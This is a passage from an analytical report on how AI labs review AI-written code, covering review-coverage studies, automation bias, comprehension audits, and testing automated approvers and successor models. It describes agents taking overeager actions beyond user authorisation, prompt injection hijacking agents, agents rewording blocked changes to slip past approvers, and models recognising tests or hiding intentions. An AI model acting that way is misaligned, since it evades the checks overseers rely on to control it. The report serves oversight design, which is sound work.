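None of this visibly lowered quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, which seems right, but it is weak evidence that the lost human review did not matter. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, and their share held steady only because the number of pull requests rose faster. Developers may also have used AI for the safer changes. Most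 importantly, people revert a change when they notice a fault, and they were now reading less of the code. The web-page filter would easily pass this test because it runs without errors, so nobody would have a reason to revert it.

Bodkin and colleagues studied a wider range of projects in less detail, examining 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, a person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more contributors.

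Human review was least common for what the paper calls fleet accounts, which use automation to submit changes in bulk and merged at least 300 in at least one three-month period of the study. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Newer projects account for most of the fall, because the June figure was 44% in repositories that were active throughout the study. The researchers identified fleet accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much of their work came from AI.

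Human reviewers left fewer comments per line almost everywhere. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention. Their monthly counts suggest a more specific explanation, which is that changes became much longer while reviewers left nearly as many comments on each one. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

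Neither study can show what happens at frontier laboratories. One covers a single company in a different business, with generous AI budgets. The other covers public work and could detect AI use only where a tool had left a label. A laboratory may review its training code more strictly than either group reviews ordinary software, and it has stronger AI reviewers. It may also have a worse shortage of people to read the code, because its output is growing faster. The laboratories publish figures on how much code AI writes, but not on how much of it people read or understand. The two studies didn't measure understanding either, since a comment or a click on "approve" is only indirect evidence of it.

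### How much people can read

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), which describes the company's system for approving low-risk changes automatically, starts from the premise that a process in which people read most changes "does not scale". A company can check whether this is true of its own process with a short calculation:

reviewers needed = changes per day × minutes per careful review ÷ minutes each reviewer can give per day

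He and colleagues recorded about 1.4 pull requests per developer on each active day in early 2025, with a median length of 35 lines. In April 2026 they recorded 2.5, with a median of 61 lines. At these rates, a company with 200 engineers would go from 280 changes a day to 500. Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes for the shorter changes and 20 for the longer ones, and a reviewer can read closely for two hours a day before her attention fades.

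At the start, the company had 280 changes to review at 12 minutes each. Each reviewer had 120 minutes, so it needed 28 reviewers. By the end, it has 500 changes that take 20 minutes each, and it needs 84. If it expands its pool of reviewers by half, as the company in the study did, it has 42, who can read 252 of the 500 changes carefully. It could instead give every change ten minutes, which would look better in the records because every change would have a human reviewer, but each review would get half the time it needs.

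Delegation saves reviewers a lot of time. If an automated approver takes 300 of the changes, the 42 reviewers need about 67 of their 84 hours to read the remaining 200 at 20 minutes each. They could use the other 17 hours to check about one in six of the delegated changes. But the changes left to people are the harder ones, and if those take 40 minutes each on average, the same reviewers can read only 126 of the 200. The company should therefore measure how long people take to carefully review the kinds of changes it won't delegate, and set the number of changes it lets through each day accordingly.

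He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and tracking the code that people no longer review. Without such targets, managers see the gain in speed every week but have no figure for the review it displaced. The company in the study counted merged pull requests, which measured only the gain.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with a full twenty minutes may still not form her own view because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are especially hard to correct in code review because the reviewer may never look at the lines with the fault.

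*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from a ChatGPT review that they could edit, discard or add to. When they started from the AI review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed out. They found no more high-severity issues than reviewers working unaided. They also saved no time, even in a further condition that simulated excellent automated support. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that the AI reviews did lead people to find more low-severity issues.

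Keeping 89% of the issues doesn't necessarily indicate bias, since many of them were presumably real. The shift in attention is more troubling, because it undermines the reason for having two reviewers. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of serious faults and a person working alone misses 30%. If their misses were independent, only 6% of faults would get past both. But if the person looks only where the AI points, 20% will, and a company that assumed independence would underestimate how many faults get through.

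The experiment was small and used a model that is now old. Current AI reviewers probably miss fewer faults, but people may also trust them more, and this study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

One remedy is to have reviewers read the change and record their verdict and main worry before they open the AI's review. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first should help because, according to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Asking the AI to explain itself is less dependable. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

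Reviewers take longer when they must decide before seeing the AI's verdict, so a company would reserve this for changes where an error would be serious. It can also plant a few known faults in a reviewer's queue, block them from merging, and count how many she catches. This would show whether she would stop a bad change that the AI had passed, which is unclear from her ordinary record. The company should tell reviewers it does this, or they will reasonably feel tricked.

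Fatigue makes all of this worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks permission so often that its user stops paying attention. They also cite findings that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. They recommend rotating people out of oversight work and training them to recognise their own tiredness. Fewer, larger requests would probably help too.

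### Whether approvers can still judge the work

Skill is harder to restore than attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their job, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. If AI writes nearly all the code, the people who approve it may gradually lose the ability to judge it, and newcomers may never develop that ability.

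Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects people learning a new tool. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Some used an AI assistant to complete two coding tasks and others worked without one, and all then took a quiz on what they had just used. The Decoder describes a chart showing average scores of around 50% with AI and 65% without it. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, gives the gap as 17%, apparently meaning percentage points. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, but the difference was not statistically significant.

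InfoQ reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a separate experiment with logic puzzles, also found that participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and that people asked more often when help cost them less.

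These experiments were short, and learning a library differs from approving a training recipe. The assistant in the Trio trial was also based on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. Still, the participants had worked with the code minutes earlier, which is more contact than many approvers have with the changes they sign.

A company has to test people's understanding by questioning them, because it cannot measure understanding from what they produce, and asking them how well they understand is not much better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but gain different amounts of skill from it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding but the lowest actual learning.

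### Comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a change have to explain it to an examiner without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose the method, compare it to a thesis defence. They propose using outside auditors as examiners, who would need to be embedded in the laboratory with access similar to that of its staff.

The auditors first select a contribution, meaning a piece of work with its own purpose, such as a new dataset, an experiment or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. The auditors choose some contributions because they are important or new, some because of warning signs such as a sudden drop in review comments, and others at random.

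The auditors then prepare in secret, reading the code, experimental results and records of decisions, and drawing up their questions. The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place soon enough that the team cannot fill the gaps in its knowledge first. If the meeting does not happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

Teams may cram for the audits, but short notice limits how much they can. The auditors also ask what the team understood when it did the work, look for records from that time and follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. Some cramming would be welcome. If engineers start studying their own recent work because any of it might come up, the audits will have improved their understanding before the questions begin. Bodkin and colleagues expect a similar effect, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable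 for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The meeting might last ninety minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. For each important aspect, at least one person present must be able to answer questions.

The proposal requires different depths of understanding for different subjects, to address the objection that everyone would fail because nobody fully understands neural networks. The table gives example questions for the web-page filter.

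| Required depth | Subjects | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions | What does the filter do with a page that exists in two languages? |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results | In which languages did the small model get worse? |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | Why did the model improve at arithmetic? ("We don't know" is acceptable.) |

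This is a reasonable answer to the objection, because most of what an approver needs to know concerns decisions made by people or their agents. It also limits what a pass can mean, since a team can explain every choice in a training recipe without knowing what the resulting model will do.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with a fictional team whose software tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and sends the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and he replies that the software excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened. The team fails, although people had reviewed all its pull requests and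 review times had been normal.

In a second fictional case, an engineer has rerun a test after a strange result and cannot say what caused that result. His reasoning is flawed, but he knows what he left unresolved and can discuss the flaw, so his team passes the audit. The audit tests whether the team understands its work, and errors of scientific judgement are addressed in recommendations. The approver still has to decide whether a change is a good idea, even when its makers fully understand it.

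There are three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and a deadline for closing it. A failure means the team could not explain something important or showed a pattern of poor understanding. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. An executive is responsible for seeing that this happens. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases.

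Contributions to a successor should be audited before its training run, because a later pause can hold the model back but cannot undo their effects on it.

Staff could become scapegoats because so much depends on the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by grading the team as a whole and ruling out disciplinary action or worse performance reviews after a failure. Colleagues will still remember whose answer stopped the release. The protection would be stronger if the company also asked whether workload had caused the failure. A team that merged three times as much code as last year with the same number of people may have failed because its managers asked for too much.

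### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample, so they need to know how likely that sample is to reveal a problem. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, if their results are independent. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired detection probability d and solving for n gives

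n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up.

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, this is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. Sixteen would fall short by a hair, at 98.998%. The formula reproduces all nine numbers that Bodkin and colleagues give:

| Chance of finding at least one failure | Audits needed if 5% would fail | If 10% would fail | If 25% would fail |
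|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| 99% | 90 | 44 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large laboratory, but a clean result would not prove that failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 10%, all seventeen would come back clean about one time in six. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, a true rate of 25% would appear to be 15%, and the number of audits needed for 99% detection would rise from 17 to 29. Failures may also cluster in one overworked team, so auditors should spread their random choices across the organisation.

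Random audits can reveal that understanding is declining overall, but they give little protection against any single bad change. If a laboratory produces 400 contributions in a quarter and the auditors choose 17 at random, each has about a 4% chance of selection. The laboratory should audit every new training recipe and the start of every successor's training run.

When an automated approver decides on a change, auditors need a different approach because no human claims to have read it. They could question the person accountable for the delegation about its scope, the tests used to justify it, and the kinds of fault the approver tends to miss.

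The most serious objection is that nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, without the power to stop anything. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in. Two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and one criterion for the pilot's success would be that they agreed at least 90% of the time.

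A pilot could establish what the audits cost and whether the grades are consistent. However, as Bodkin and colleagues concede, if it found few gaps in understanding, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy. The auditors could find out by asking the same questions, at the same short notice, of engineers from other teams who had no part in the work. If those engineers also passed, the questions would be too easy.

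## Testing an automated approver before relying on it

A team can show in a comprehension audit that it understands a change, but an automated approver needs a different test, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of a change even when its verdict is wrong. The company can run the approver on changes with known faults and count its mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a company collects 10,000 past changes and determines that 100 were harmful. The approver decides each one without seeing how it turned out. It blocks 90 of the harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones.

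| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Blocked | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false approval rate is the share of harmful changes that the approver lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false block rate is the share of harmless changes that it stops, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The company needs both figures, because an approver could score perfectly on the first by blocking everything, or on the second by approving everything. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because this approver is right in 97.9% of cases, while one that approved every change would be right in 99%.

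The approver's usefulness also depends on how many of the changes it receives are harmful. In the example, about one approved change in a thousand is harmful, and fewer than a third of the blocks are justified. If the proposers improved until only 10 changes in 10,000 were harmful, the same approver would let 1 through and still block about 200 harmless ones. More than 95% of its blocks would then be mistaken, and engineers would probably start to override them without reviewing the changes.

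The totals can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful changes were minor, 15 serious and 5 grave, and the approver caught 78 of the minor changes, 10 of the serious ones and 2 of the grave ones. Its false approval rate is still 10% overall, but 60% for grave changes. With only five grave cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the company needs to test the approver on many more grave changes than it would find in an ordinary month's work.

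Results can differ just as much by kind of fault. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. One developer's model wrote the material, and GPT-5.4, the strongest reviewer from any other developer, found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the places where something necessary was missing. Song matched findings to errors with software and did not check the matches by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain. But omissions are plausibly harder to find, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The web-page filter's fault was an omission, since nobody had told it to check how much of each language it removed.

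A company can take harmful changes for its test from past incidents, faults that reviewers caught, and faults that it plants itself. Past incidents are real but include only the faults that somebody noticed. Planted faults can cover failures that have never happened, though they are often cruder than natural ones. It makes sense to use all three sources, report the results for each separately, and hide some of the changes from the people who tune the approver.

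### What laboratories have measured

In the retrospective test described earlier, Anthropic's code reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had all got past the engineers, so its false approval rate for ordinary faults is probably lower. Anthropic does not break the result down by severity or give a false block rate. Without that rate, the result cannot show whether the reviewer would make a good approver, because a reviewer that objected to a random third of changes would also catch about a third of the bugs.

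Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that, in use, OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors alter their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. In a test limited to bugs that people had already identified, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than of those in human code. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder to find.

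OpenAI tuned this reviewer to raise few false alarms, even though it would miss some bugs as a result, because engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. That is reasonable for an adviser, but if the company made the same reviewer an approver, every bug it didn't flag would go straight into the codebase. It would therefore need to be tuned to flag problems much more readily.

Both companies have published error rates for a different job, approving the actions of coding agents. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow the command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature for OpenAI's Codex. Both companies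 tested for overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI also tested for prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page hijacks the agent.

| Approver | Test cases | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
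| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The rows for the two products are not comparable, because each company wrote its own cases. The 17% figure is the most realistic one for harmful actions, but it is based on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

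Anthropic's figures also show that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A fast first check, instructed to block when in doubt, misses only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the blocked actions cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For changes where a miss would be serious, a company might prefer to use only the first check and send everything it blocks to a person.

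OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, in a comparison with requests that users had approved. This shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but it doesn't show that the approvals were right unless the users had checked what they approved. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they had. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, a company should not assume that routine human approvals are correct when it uses them to test an automated approver.

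### Why these rates do not carry over to changes in a model

An action is usually a single command, which the approver can compare with what the user asked for. If the command deletes the wrong files, somebody will probably notice soon, so a developer can collect many cases with known outcomes. If the approver wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

A user's request can't settle whether a new training recipe is safe. The recipe's effects appear after training, often as small shifts in how often a model does something, and the company may never learn that approving it was a mistake. The company may also have only a few dozen earlier recipes to test an approver on. So even if an approver has an excellent record on commands, the company may not know how well it judges recipes.

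An automated approver might not check the relevant change at all. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its current project without a check, on the grounds that people can review those edits later through version control. Writing a program that filters web pages would be an edit of this kind. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand on an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions, partly because many of them were made through file edits. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so its result doesn't show how auto mode performs in ordinary use. Still, a company should find out which changes bypass its approver before it quotes an error rate.

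### Adding a second reviewer

A company might respond to the 10 harmful changes that got through by adding another AI reviewer. If the second reviewer also catches 90% of harmful changes, and its misses are independent of the first one's, it will miss 1 of the 10. If it misses 60% of what the first one missed, 6 will still get through. Its catch rate when tested alone could be 90% in both cases, so the company has to test both reviewers on the same harmful changes and count the ones that neither catches.

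The second reviewer also increases the number of harmless changes blocked, from 198 to 392 if it blocks 2% of them independently of the first and either reviewer can stop a change.

The experiment with paid testers shows how to do the count. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. So the testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, even though they are people and it is a model, and adding them would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

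Two language models may have even more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% measures how often two wrong models agree, while the example above concerns how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Both point to the risk that a second model may miss the same fault as the first.

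Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote does not show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

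These studies used questions with short answers. A code review has more ways to go wrong, so reviewers' mistakes might overlap less. The voting result also matters less for approval if a single objection sends a change to a person. A fault that only one of the fifteen models noticed would then still reach a person, but so would false alarms from the other fourteen.

### Models that favour their own work

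The overlap is likely to be worst when the approver is the same model that proposed the change. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing whose they were. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how persuasive each one's errors were, they found that all six had higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

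Asking the model to solve the problem again without showing it the first answer did not help much. It repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. The model did better when it had to check one specific, observable detail that the right answer depended on. For the web-page filter, that would mean asking the reviewer to count the removed pages in each language instead of asking whether the filter looks sound. These results come from small models and medical images, so the numbers may be quite different for a frontier model that reads code.

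Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In another medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding authorship removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges apparently gave higher rankings to the kind of answer they would have written themselves.

Other results are less consistent. A model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses the need to adjust for quality before calling such a preference a bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge with the other judges and found that two slightly favoured their own family, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark,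 found no strong pattern of judges favouring their families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The evidence for bias is stronger when a model judges its own mistakes, as happens when a company uses the same model to propose and approve changes, than when it judges a relative's work in general.

### Whether an approver from another developer helps

The broadest comparison suggests that an approver works better when it comes from a different model family than the proposer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured how much more often an answer was right if a model had checked and accepted it. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving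 the problems also tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. If this applies to code, a company that upgrades its proposer and approver to the same new model could end up with a worse check.

Song's experiment is consistent with this, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. According to Song's logs, the material came from Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors. Two reviews by Claude found 64, as many as GPT-5.4 found in a single review. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding a review by a small, cheap model from another developer was no better than adding a second review by Claude.

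Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that having a different model review code can make results worse. They gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and had each model review both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code, and it submitted a final program instead of a verdict.

| Who wrote the draft | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after Codex's review |
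|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing each other's drafts, Claude repaired 26 of Codex's and broke 5, while Codex repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. An approver can't break a program this way because it only accepts or rejects, but the same misjudgements would lead it to block working programs. Part of the benefit of review depends on the reviewer's capability, as Codex gained 13 percentage points from reviewing its own drafts and another 5 when Claude reviewed them instead.

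An approver from another developer is worth trying if it is about as capable as the proposer at the work being reviewed. The company should choose the two reviewers that together miss the fewest serious faults in its own tests, whichever developers they come from. It may be unwilling to send its training code to a competitor's model. It could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, but it would have to check that the model was capable enough to help.

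### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the approver makes no mistakes at all in a test. As with comprehension audits, n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

A test of 300 trials with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

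The kind of trial needed depends on which rate the test is meant to bound. A test that bounds the false approval rate needs every trial to be a harmful change, and few companies have 30,000 of those. Ordinary changes can serve as trials if the aim is to bound the share of all changes that are harmful and still get approved, but someone has to check whether each approved change was harmless. Reviewing 30,000 changes carefully would take 10,000 hours at twenty minutes each, and the reviewers would still miss some faults.

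The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4% for each model. But ten runs of one scenario may well come out the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

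Even 30,000 independent trials would support a claim only about changes like those in the test. An approver may also behave differently in use for reasons unrelated to the changes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more lenient towards a risky action or faulty code when it appeared as their own previous turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect. Developers often test with fixed examples presented by a user, so they can overestimate how reliably the model will judge what it has just done. The remedy is to open a new session for every review and to run the tests through the same software that the company will use for real approvals.

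An agent may reword a blocked change and submit it again, which gives a harmful change several chances to pass. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of approval, the change has a 27% chance of getting through within three attempts. A test that submits each change only once would miss this, so the company should test whole sequences of attempts and limit how many an agent can make. Auto mode, for example, returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

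Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and look more carefully than usual. Planted faults can reveal the test, especially if each one sits alone in otherwise perfect code. The company can ask people to tell its planted changes from real ones, and if they can do it easily, the model probably can too. The test is harder to recognise if the company mixes the planted changes into the ordinary queue, with a separate safeguard that prevents them from taking effect. Even then, no number of passed tests can prove that the approver behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

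### From trial to authority

Because tests leave so much open, a company should give an approver authority gradually and keep checking it afterwards.

Testing can begin with a trial in which the approver records a verdict on every change, but people still make the decisions without seeing its verdicts. At 500 changes a day, a trial of 10,000 changes takes twenty working days. Another person then examines every case in which the approver and the human reviewer disagreed, and a random sample of those in which they agreed, since both may have been wrong. Planting faults in some of the changes also helps, because a month of ordinary work may not contain a serious one. The company should decide what results would be good enough before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a reason to move the threshold.

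If the results are good enough, the approver gets authority over one narrow class of changes, under the rules for delegation described earlier. The web-page filters used only in experiments would be a sensible start. OpenAI's documentation for *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the agent gains no new access when a model replaces the user as reviewer. The same should hold for an approver of changes. The company also has to check that its software enforces the limit. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that GitHub, where many companies keep their code, can count a bot's approval towards the number required. A change that needs two approvals may then go through after only one person has seen it, so the company has to require a person's approval explicitly.

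Once the approver is deciding cases, people re-review a random sample of the changes it approved, without reading its reasons first. In the example, 10 of the 9,712 approved changes are harmful. Re-reviewing a sample of 500 would take about 167 hours at twenty minutes each, and the sample would have a 41% chance of including any of the 10. If the reviewers found none, the upper bound on the harmful share would be 0.6% by the 3/n rule, or nearly 60 of the approved changes. Like random comprehension audits, random re-review can reveal a general decline but will miss most individual faults. The company should also re-review the approved changes with the widest reach, and keep those results separate so that they don't distort the estimate. It should re-review some blocked changes too, or it will not notice when the false block rate rises.

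Every update to the model behind the approver requires a new test before the new model has any authority. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company should review each newly missed case, because one of them may be a serious fault that it was relying on the approver to stop. An update to the proposer also calls for a retest. If an outside supplier provides the approver, the company should use a fixed version where it can, so that the model doesn't change without its knowledge.

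The company should also write down in advance when the approver will lose its authority. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A grave fault gets through | People take over that class of changes the same day |
| Re-review finds three or more harmful changes in a sample of 500 | People take over until the approver passes a new test |
| The share of changes blocked doubles or halves within a week | People take over while someone finds out why |
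| Nobody has done the random re-review for two weeks | The authority lapses |
| The model behind the approver or the main proposer changes | The authority is on hold until a retest |

If the approver in the example still performed as it did in the test, a sample of 500 would contain three or more harmful changes less than 2% of the time. A stricter limit would more often withdraw authority from an approver that had not got worse, and a looser one would leave a failing approver in place for longer.

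People can take over from a failing approver only if they have time. A company that has reassigned all its reviewers will be tempted to keep the approver, so it should plan to slow the flow of proposals until human reviewers can keep up. Someone also has to recheck the changes the approver has passed since its last successful test, starting with those that other systems have inherited. If one of these changes has already gone into a trained model, the people who decide how that model may be used need to know.

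## Approving a successor more capable than its approver

An automated approver can build a track record on code changes because a company makes thousands of them. The same company trains few successors, and each may differ from the last in ways that earlier results do not cover. The approver also cannot work out in advance everything a more capable model will do. That model may go on to approve others, so one mistake can affect every later generation.

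### Judging a system without predicting it

Suppose model A must decide whether its successor, B, is fit to take over code review. If A could predict B's decision on every code change, A could already do B's job. To the extent that B is better, A has to judge it without knowing what it will decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who stressed how hard it is to predict machines smarter than people. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's review of how an agent could reason reliably about such a successor. They call such reasoning Vingean reflection.

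An approver can sometimes have good reason to trust a system more capable than itself. *Vingean reflection*, an Alignment Forum article, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to expect it to choose moves that would help it win. Trust in a language model is harder to justify in this way, because nobody writes its way of reasoning line by line, as the programmers did with Deep Blue's search. The result is also harder to check than that of a chess game, since a company may not learn for years whether a successor was a good judge of the models after it.

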